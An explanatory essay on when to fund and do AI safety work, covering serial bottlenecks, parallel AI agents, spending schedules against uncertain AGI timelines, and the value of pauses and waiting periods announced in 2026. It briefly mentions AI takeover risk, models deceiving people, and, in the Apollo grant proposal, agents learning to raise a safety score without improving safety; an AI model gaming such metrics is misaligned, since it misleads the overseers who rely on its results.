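Doubling the number of people working on a problem often doesn't halve the time it takes to solve. Toby Ord uses a skyscraper to explain serial depth in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Builders need the structure of one storey before they can start on the next, so the building takes a minimum time however many people work on it. Research can also have a minimum time, when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

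Even where people can work in parallel, adding more of them brings diminishing returns. Fred Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he called this rule an outrageous oversimplification. Newcomers take time to become useful, and training them takes time from the people already doing the work. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows faster than the team, from 10 pairs among five people to 45 among ten.

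A common formula for effective labour allows for these losses without going as far as Brooks. If a team grows to m times its present size, its output per year grows by a factor of

m^λ, with λ between 0 and 1

At λ = 1, a team needs twice the people to do twice the work, but at λ = 0.5 it needs four times as many. Doubling the budget in the running example then raises annual progress from 20 effective units to only 28. With three years left, the total reaches 185 instead of 220. That is 0.21 doublings more than the original budget would achieve, and it adds 3.1 points to the chance of success. The $60 million now produces only $31 million of benefit, so the doubling no longer pays for itself.

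This formula still lets a large enough team finish arbitrarily fast. Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing, sets a limit. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, N teams finish it faster than one team by a factor of

1 / [(1 − p) + p/N]

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies this to people who direct AI agents, with the decisions that need human judgment as the serial part. For a project that would take one team ten years, six of them parallel, the law gives the following:

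- Two teams need seven years.
- Six teams need five years.
- Sixty teams need 4.1 years.
- No number of teams needs less than four.

If the deadline is three years away, funding more teams achieves nothing. If it is slightly more than four years away, success is possible but very expensive.

People rarely know the serial minimum any better than the threshold. Suppose there is a 40% chance that three years is long enough, and that this chance is independent of how much effort the problem takes. Doubling the budget, with no losses from crowding, then adds 0.4 × 6.9 = 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.9. Work that shortens the sequence, such as developing a faster test, raises the 40% chance.

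Serial depth is a reason to start early, but Ord was less certain of it than of the other timing considerations he discussed. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and starting too early risks working on the wrong problem.

### How far AI agents shorten the sequence

AI agents can shorten research by doing more at once and by finishing each step faster. The gain is clearest where a researcher would otherwise wait for a computer. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier agents that paused while each experiment ran, and so could test only 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day on demanding machine-learning tasks. The paper's own system runs eight experiments at once on eight processors and tests about eight times as many candidates. On 30 machine-learning competitions, it reached an average rank better than 81.5% of entrants after 24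 hours and 83.1% after 72. Most of the gain came on the first day, so extending a one-day deadline would have helped little.

A team of agents can do worse than a single agent when each step depends on the one before. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams and single agents given the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, the best team arrangement scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task with sequential constraints, every team arrangement scored 39% to 70% lower. The fixed budget matters because a team uses part of it for coordination, whereas a funder in a hurry could pay for more computing.

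Waiting for checks also limits the gain. In *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026), agents repaired software made of separate modules. With 32 modules and instant checks, working in parallel cut the estimated time from 15.3 minutes to 4.1. With eight modules, the team was 1.4 times as fast as a single agent when checks were instant, but slower than one agent when each took five minutes.

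Economist Phil Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he notes that new copies can start with all the knowledge of existing ones, without years of training. He expects a large one-off jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once, but he expects some limit to remain. Experiments still contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments without making any single one faster. Copies of the same model also tend to share blind spots.

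Small-scale evidence is consistent with this. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that built the same two features twice within 13 minutes, although they shared notes and one had posted a claim to the work. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks. On one of these three, it raised the average best score by 21%, but the second half of the budget added only 1.2%. Better coordination might remove some of these losses. These results come from teams of a few agents, so they are weak evidence of the limit for thousands.

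People remain part of the sequence too. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its research staff, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottleneck. Automation is uneven, according to OpenAI's November figures, which Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. On their own, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

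Outside computing, much of the delay has little to do with thinking. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics and biosafety approvals, access to protected genomic data, and legal agreements between universities, all of which take many months. Liang adds clinical trials, which would still take years even if an AI system designed the perfect drug in seconds.

How much AI helps with a deadline depends on which steps it speeds up. In the ten-year project, suppose AI makes half of the four years of serial work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The project's minimum length falls to 2.2 years, and eight teams can meet a three-year deadline that no number of teams could meet before. If AI speeds up only the parallel work, the minimum stays at four years and the deadline still can't be met.

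### The millennium bug, a coded message and an asteroid

Before the Y2K repair, many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Everyone knew the date decades ahead, but for many systems the deadline was soft, because repairs after 1 January 2000 were still worth making. Programmers could also postpone the problem by twenty years with a cheap fix that made a program read 00 to 19, say, as 2000 to 2019. The work was divisible too, since a company with a repaired payroll system could pay its staff whether or not another company had fixed its billing. For most of the economy, then, a manager could sensibly ask what fraction of the problem a doubled budget would solve, as long as the money came early enough to use. An all-or-nothing deadline fits better where one failure could have brought down a whole network.

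Cotton-Barratt says his speed-up model doesn't fit the case of a single coded message broken with techniques that nobody expects to use again. Breaking it brings one benefit instead of a yearly stream, but that alone doesn't create a deadline. If the message orders an attack for tomorrow morning, v(t) drops to nearly zero tomorrow. If it is a diplomat's letter from the sixteenth century, v(t) is almost flat, because historians lose little by reading it a year later. Extra money for the letter has little speed-up value and no deadline value. It matters only if nobody would otherwise have broken the code or if it saves later codebreakers some work.

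An asteroid on a known collision course has a fixed date of impact, but the deadline for deflecting it comes much earlier. Engineers have to build a spacecraft, launch it and wait for it to arrive, and the push then needs time to carry the asteroid off course. On a simple straight-line estimate, moving the asteroid sideways by one Earth radius takes a push of about 2 centimetres per second ten years before impact, and about 20 centimetres per second one year before. So the threshold rises as the date approaches, and effort that would have been enough early on may fall short later. Once deflection is no longer possible, more money for it achieves nothing, but money for evacuation can still save lives until the last days.

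## When the date itself is uncertain

Astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will hit, but nobody knows how long people have to make AI safe. Those who work on the problem usually take the deadline to be the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A person's AI timelines are their probabilities for when it will arrive. If those probabilities cover several decades, planning for one date can go badly wrong, even when that date is the best guess.

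### Early dates count for more than their probability

Suppose the running example has a hard deadline in 5, 20 or 45 years, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The chance of success is then an average over the dates:

chance of success = Σ p(d) × F(R(d))

Here p(d) is the probability that the deadline comes at date d, R(d) is the total effort by then, and F is again the probability that the threshold lies at or below that amount. The table uses the log-uniform threshold between 100 and 10,000 units.

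| Deadline | Probability | Total by then | Added by doubling the annual budget, in points | Added by one extra unit today, in points | Share of that unit's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 200 | 8.8 | 0.109 | 45% |
| 20 years | 40% | 500 | 12.8 | 0.043 | 36% |
| 45 years | 40% | 1,000 | 13.9 | 0.022 | 18% |

As with a known date, a nearer deadline leaves less time to spend a doubled budget, but each extra dollar is added to a smaller total. So someone who comes to expect an earlier deadline should lower their estimate of what doubling the budget would achieve and raise their estimate of what an extra dollar would achieve.

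One extra unit adds 0.048 percentage points on average, and nearly half of that comes from a scenario with a one-in-five chance. Someone who planned for the average date, 27 years away, would estimate 0.034 points, about 30% too low.

This depends on people having little idea where the threshold is. If they know it is roughly 1,000 units, as in the narrow lognormal belief used earlier, the five-year scenario supplies less than 1% of the extra unit's value, because 200 units would almost certainly be too few. The 45-year scenario supplies 61%.

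### Which work to do first

The best time to act also depends on the kind of work. In 2014, Ord considered when different kinds of work on existential risks (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) do the most good. His main reason to wait was nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what will help. Someone could spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

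Apart from serial depth, he gave three reasons to start some work early:

- **Course setting.** If people are heading in the wrong direction, correcting them sooner saves more effort.
- **Self-improvement.** A degree or a better-run organisation brings benefits for every year that remains.
- **Growth.** An early hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred hours of work later, at least until the people who are easiest to recruit have joined.

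He thought that using labour to grow the field or set a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended building up the field first and leaving most specialised research for later decades, except for early research that shows whether a risk is real or gives the field academic credibility. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading researchers was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years, plenty of time for growth to produce results. If AI came much sooner, the field would still be recruiting when the research was needed.

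### AI soon and AI later

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work aimed at these early scenarios with work aimed at later ones. "Soon" meant within 20 years, and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away. He assumed logarithmic returns because nobody knew how hard the problem was. If people will have done r units of relevant work by the deadline, one more unit adds t / (r × ln 2) to the chance of success, where t is again per-doubling tractability. He took t to be about the same in both scenarios, so it drops out of the comparison. The value of a unit of work is then proportional to

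v = p × n / r

where p is the probability of the scenario and n is how relevant today's work would be in it. Nearsightedness enters through n, because people have a better idea of what AI will look like if it comes soon.

A handful of researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the ratios.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon / later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon / later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
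| Total work by the deadline, later / soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, later / soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early AI came out about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early AI was only about a fifth as likely.

That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't change how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that effort grows exponentially, with each year's growth proportional to the work done so far. Raising the work done to date by 1% then raises the total by 1% at every later date. On a logarithmic curve, an extra 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so r drops out. The value of a unit of work is proportional to p / h, where h is the work already done. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so under this model work aimed at later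 AI is about 1.5 times as valuable.

He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two. Combining the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153, although nobody necessarily held all the extreme views at once. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and leaned weakly towards doing more for early scenarios. One of his reasons was that people hate to look silly. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, a person who spends twenty years preparing for that has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted them.

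These figures are a few people's estimates from 2015, when arrival before 2035 seemed unlikely. If the two scenarios were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, the models would give 15 and 3. But the other ratios would also need new estimates, because far more people now work on the early scenario.

### Spending a fortune against an unknown date

Cotton-Barratt's models value one extra unit, whereas a large funder has to plan decades of spending. Money spent now helps if AI comes soon. Money left invested grows, and can pay for more research if AI comes late. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, looked for the best schedule for a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Their model works as follows:

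1. The funder starts with $4 billion. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% eventually.
2. Spending builds up two stocks, research and influence over the people developing AI. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling spending on influence produces 1.15 times as much new influence.
3. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date. Influence halves in under three years without further spending, and it becomes more expensive as others compete for it.
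4. The two stocks combine into a level of preparedness, S. The chance of success if AGI arrives is an S-shaped function of it, Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))), where S₀ is the level that gives even odds and l sets how steep the curve is.
5. The funder chooses the schedule with the highest value of ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt, where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, mainly covers other disasters that would make the work pointless.

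The integral is the continuous version of the sum over dates in the running example. The table gives the best average annual spending for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

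Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3% a year. Greater difficulty is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near and slower if it is far away, probably because of the S-curve. If AGI is far away, the funder has time to let the money grow before trying to reach the steep part of the curve, but if it is near, saved money is likely to come too late.

The exact rates deserve little weight. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he spent at least five minutes on each of his guesses, "sometimes no more". When he varied nearly all of them at once, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt the following month. A funder with less money should save more at first to reach the steep part of the curve later. The model also leaves out research that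 other people would do anyway, and it assumes the funder can't change the arrival date.

Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a late warning that tells the funder exactly when AGI will arrive. Spending 10% of the money in the last six months gave a result 36% better than having no warning, and spending 20% in the last year gave one 56% better. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also raised the best rate of spending beforehand. But Cook later described this part of the model as "subtly problematic", after a criticism from Trammell, and said he had not recalculated the results. (The rates in the table assume no warning.)

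### Betting on one scenario

A funder who expects AGI soon might decide that success would then be hopeless and save everything in case AGI comes late. In Cook and Corlouer's model, this is only occasionally the best plan. The chance of success has to be very low now but rise steeply at a level of preparedness that the funder can reach within a few decades. Other disasters also have to be unlikely in the meantime, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much. In their example, the chance of success would have been 0.1% if AGI had arrived at once. The threshold of roughly 1,000 units in the running example likewise puts almost all the value of extra work in the later scenarios.

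The opposite bet is to spend fast even though AGI will probably come late. It can be right when influence is essential and either fades quickly or is about to become much more expensive.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, argues that which timelines to plan for depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Someone who expects disaster by default may do best to focus on long timelines, where success is more likely. Someone who expects things to go well should focus on unusually short ones, where most of the remaining danger lies. He also notes that it's easier to switch from short-timeline plans to longer ones than the reverse, because if AI arrives late there is time to make new plans. He suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines.

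### What money is for afterwards

Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reached much lower spending rates with a model that has an explicit threshold. Humanity survives if people have done enough safety research when AGI arrives, and dies out otherwise. The amount of research needed and the arrival date are both uncertain, and each follows a lognormal distribution. The funder decides once a decade how much to spend.

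If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Dickens's 5% and Cook and Corlouer's 25–35% for short timelines differ partly because the models count different things as valuable. Dickens assumes that any money left after AGI arrives safely can still do good, whereas Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also counted only survival, and it led to far higher spending, in some conditions the whole budget at once. Cook has since said that money will most likely not be useful after AGI, which favours giving faster. In both models, nearer dates call for faster spending.

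In a discussion under the post, Dickens adapted the model to people's time. He assumed that the field had 1% of the workers it needed, that it could grow by 20% a year through recruiting and training, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to only recruit and train until 2050. This takes Ord's growth argument to an extreme, and it would leave an even chance that AGI arrives before anyone has done direct work. Dickens was not sure that he had modelled the idea correctly.

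### Forecasts in 2026

Timelines have shortened considerably since Ord's 2014 essay, but they remain wide. In March 2026, Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, put his own median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away. In July he still thought it was likely a decade away, according to the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known proponents of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yet he gives a 10% chance that it will take until after 2050. The newsletter Multiplier summarises the views of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. (These are different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable.)

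Ord concludes that slow projects are still worth starting. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He thinks governments should prepare more for early AI, but that people already working on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take longer.

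The 80% figure covers only the risk of being too late. Ord adds that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which can matter more than that risk. Multiplier combines both effects in an example about a master's degree in public policy. The degree takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes the student 40% more effective from 2029 until the end of 2036. If AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, seven years of work without the degree would achieve exactly as much as five years with it.

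Multiplier uses a spread of dates for the decisions that will matter most, based on Greenblatt's rough estimates, instead of a single deadline. It then weights each period by leverage, meaning how much a person's work can change the outcome then. This is Cotton-Barratt's p × n / r, with n / r estimated as one number.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
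| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The degree comes out slightly ahead with the unadjusted shares, at 63 to 60 (1.4 × 45, against 15 + 45), but behind with the adjusted shares, at about 60 to 87. The break-even point is a leverage of only 1.2 before 2029, so the decision depends almost entirely on a multiplier that nobody knows well. The figures of 3 and 1/3 come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and Multiplier warns that they may be totally wrong.

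Success may also be worth more at some dates than at others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. It also estimates that such a future would be worth 55–90% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, in which authoritarian countries are more likely to lead. By these estimates, and leaving aside how likely each scenario is, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

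They think experienced researchers who can start at once probably meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it's hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars within two years, so funders should aim closer to 2035. The authors put little trust in the numbers, and say they could have got the reverse order if they had made the estimates on a different day.

### Saving money for AI researchers

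If AI can do safety research itself, the most useful time to spend money may be after the supposed deadline has passed. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson argue for holding most philanthropic money until then. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by that point. Funders could then use thousands of AI systems as researchers, without the slow recruitment that limits organisations today. They treat AGI as a soft deadline at most, since much would remain to be decided after it arrived. They think the argument is much weaker for small donors.

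*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, suggests that a large donor should give 30–50% of their budget before the end of 2029, rather than the 5% in a draft of MacAskill's argument. Other donors interested in AI safety also hold AI shares, so their money will grow just as fast. In Manifund's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all funding, or wait for the money to grow tenfold and give $10 billion out of $1 trillion a year.

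The falling share doesn't settle the question by itself, because if AI arrives only after the later money has had its effect, the total will be close to a trillion dollars either way, and $10 billion adds ten times as much to it as $1 billion. The stronger reason to give now is that AI may arrive first. On a logarithmic curve that counts only this money, giving now adds a full doubling if AI comes early, while waiting adds about 0.015 of a doubling if it comes late, so giving now is better on average if the chance of an early arrival is above 1.3%. Counting $10 billion of past work raises the break-even chance to about 9%, still well below Greenblatt's 25% for late 2028. This comparison assumes that the field can turn an extra billion into useful work at short notice, which Forethought's authors doubt.

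Manifund also argues that organisations need years to earn trust and find out what works, so money given now creates better opportunities later. MacAskill agrees that spending of this kind will often be the best use of money today. *We need unhobbled donors* similarly argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. In the discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reader quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who objects that later money will have far less impact because by then people will either have lost already or be succeeding with plenty of funding. MacAskill's own concern is that good philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that have to come one after another, which no number of AI researchers could speed up.

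Funders could also pay for AI labour straight away. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a personal proposal by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls for spending $1–50 billion a year on safety over two to three years. One type of grant would begin with about $5 million, including $3 million for computing. The recipients would plot money spent against some measure of safety, such as the number of distinct, serious faults that their AI agents find in a model. If the results kept improving, the next grant would be $14 million and the one after that $108 million, possibly within months. The funder would see what a several-fold increase in spending achieves before committing to the next stage. The main risk is that the agents learn to raise the score without making anything safer. Under the proposal, the programme would end if that happened.

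## Delaying transformative AI or speeding up safety research

Someone who wants AI safety research to be ready before transformative AI arrives can try to speed up the research or delay the AI. Either way, more work gets done before the deadline, so both approaches can be measured in doublings of cumulative effort.

### The exchange rate between time and money

Suppose people add r units of effort a year and the deadline is T years away. Delaying it by D years adds r × D units. Raising annual effort by a fraction x until the original deadline adds r × x × T units. The two are equal when

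x = D / T

With three years left in the running example, the total by the deadline is 160 units. Delaying the deadline by one year raises that to 180, and so does spending a third more in each of the three years. The table uses the threshold distributed log-uniformly between 100 and 10,000 units.

| Years to deadline | Total by then | Total after a one-year delay | Equivalent rise in annual spending | Doublings | Added chance, in points |
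|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 140 | 100% | 0.22 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 160 | 180 | 33% | 0.17 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 300 | 320 | 10% | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 500 | 520 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.9 |

Funders pay for 20 extra units on either route, so in this simple case a delay doesn't make research cheaper. A delay has an advantage when the field is growing. If cumulative effort grows by 25% a year, a year's delay adds 0.32 doublings, however far away the deadline is. With three years left, matching that would take 51% more spending, instead of 33% in the simple case, because more research would be done in the extra year than in any year before it. If cumulative effort doubles every year, a year's delay adds a full doubling, and budgets would have to rise by 114% to match it.

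Serial depth is another reason to favour delay, because extra time lets people take more steps one after another and extra money mostly doesn't. If a team must grow fourfold to double its output, increasing output by a third takes 78% more spending. No amount of money could finish the ten-year project described earlier within three years, but six teams could finish it given a two-year delay.

A delay also helps when people don't know the serial minimum. Suppose the steps again have a 40% chance of fitting into three years, and a 50% chance of fitting into four. Without any change, the running example has a 4.1% chance of success by year three. Spending a third more raises this to 5.1%, while a year's delay raises it to 6.4%.

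### What researchers could do with the extra time

These figures assume that safety work continues at its usual rate during the delay. If half of it stopped, a year's delay would add 1.3 points instead of 2.6. A halt in AI progress might also slow the field's growth, if better AI agents are one reason for that growth. In the example with 25% growth, an extra year of constant effort adds 0.26 doublings instead of 0.32.

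The extra time may also be worth little if researchers don't yet have the right systems to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

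At 25% growth, a year or two is equivalent to 0.32 to 0.64 doublings, or a reduction of about 5 to 10 percentage points in the running example. The reduction is much larger only if the field is growing much faster or work on current models is far more productive than earlier work was.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the point about access further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers can test AGI itself and use it in their work. In one illustrative scenario, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months after AGI becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. The first 16 months therefore remove almost half of the risk, and the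 following five years remove less than a quarter of what is left.

If he is right, a year is worth much more late than early. He argues that pausing too early can even do harm, because people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. But nobody has measured these rates. A late pause also depends on companies stopping just when the system is most valuable to them, and on the system being safe enough to study.

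### Slowdowns in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to "pace" AI development. By this he meant that they should keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and let outside evaluators confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
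3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the general direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The former Trump official David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the call for a slowdown was just an attempt at regulatory capture or an election-season ploy.

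Both companies delayed some work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back training of its most powerful models in September after a security incident. It also reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January at the earliest. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects and will extend the delay if it hasn't met its safety standards by January. This is some evidence that safety work can speed up during a delay.

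Anthropic also adopted an experimental policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests that legislation initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Neither company promised to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China.

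OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) says that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative, but calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as people become more confident in safety measures and as human abilities grow (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The proposal would require developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

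Governments have mostly encouraged coordination. Amodei notes that the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and, in its Accord on Super Intelligence, advocated industry-wide measures similar to the embedded evaluators. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and pushed for a mandatory pause.

The companies' promises leave a lot to their own judgement. For example, Anthropic's promise to stop depends on what Anthropic believes about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing itself. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that a leading company can also pull its competitors towards better safety practices. He says Anthropic has repeatedly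 given up revenue or part of its lead to do so.

### How far a halt moves the deadline

D in the exchange rate is how much later dangerous AI arrives, which can be much less than the length of the halt. Lifland (2026) estimates the difference in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The last column converts the median estimates into the extra safety spending that would add as much work as the delay, assuming three years left and a constant budget.

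| Measure | Estimated delay | Equivalent rise in safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days | 0.2–0.3% |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 4 weeks | 2.6% |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | 3.5–5 months | 10–14% |

The first row refers to the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and the other two to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. For the full automation of AI research, which comes earlier in the model, the estimated delays are about two weeks and two months. Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low, and says there is wide uncertainty about the longer waiting period.

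A six-week delay amounts to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the process in which each model helps build the next. Lifland also favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, and considers this more promising than blocking individual models that lack adequate safeguards.

Computing power can also pile up during a halt. If chips and algorithms keep improving while companies train no new models, progress may be unusually fast once training resumes. With three years left, a one-year halt is worth as much as a 33% increase in safety spending if developers make up none of the lost time, but only 17% if they make up half of it. Bostrom adds that a sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because people would have had less experience with weaker systems.

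Rivals also limit how much a pause can delay the deadline. If one developer halts for a year and a competitor six months behind keeps going, the deadline moves by six months at most, and the less cautious developer may then be in front. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leader to pause until its lead is used up, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends by itself, but he estimates the current lead at a few months. Amodei similarly writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of China's.

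Lifland accepts that the American lead is too short but draws a different conclusion. The AI Futures Project thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. It recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, the project thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing.

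This plan gives up part of the lead for a chance of a much longer delay. If a six-month pause uses up the whole lead but has a 20% chance of producing a five-year agreement, the expected delay is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 years. The 20% is only an illustration, and whether this is a good bet depends on the actual probability and on how bad it would be to enter the final stretch without a lead. Bostrom considers a less ambitious option, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

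### When to stop waiting

Even a perfectly enforced delay adds risk if other dangers remain. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) distinguish "state risk" from "transition risk". State risk builds up for as long as people live in a dangerous condition, such as a world with nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, while transition risk comes from moving to a new condition. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk of AI, but it also adds state risk, which safe and powerful AI might help to remove.

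Let a(t) be the chance that AI launched at time t turns out to be safe, and let h be the yearly chance that some other catastrophe ends human civilisation first. The chance of getting past both dangers is

a(t) × e^(−h × t)

Waiting raises this number as long as a(t) grows by a larger proportion each year than h. The best time to launch is therefore when

a′(t) / a(t) = h

Bostrom credits this rule to a 2021 model by Binder. If the risk from AI, P = 1 − a, falls at a constant proportional rate k, the rule says to launch once

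P = h / (h + k)

For example, if the risk from AI falls by 10% a year (k = 0.105) and other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, people should wait until the risk from AI is down to 0.9%. If it starts at 20%, that takes 29 years.

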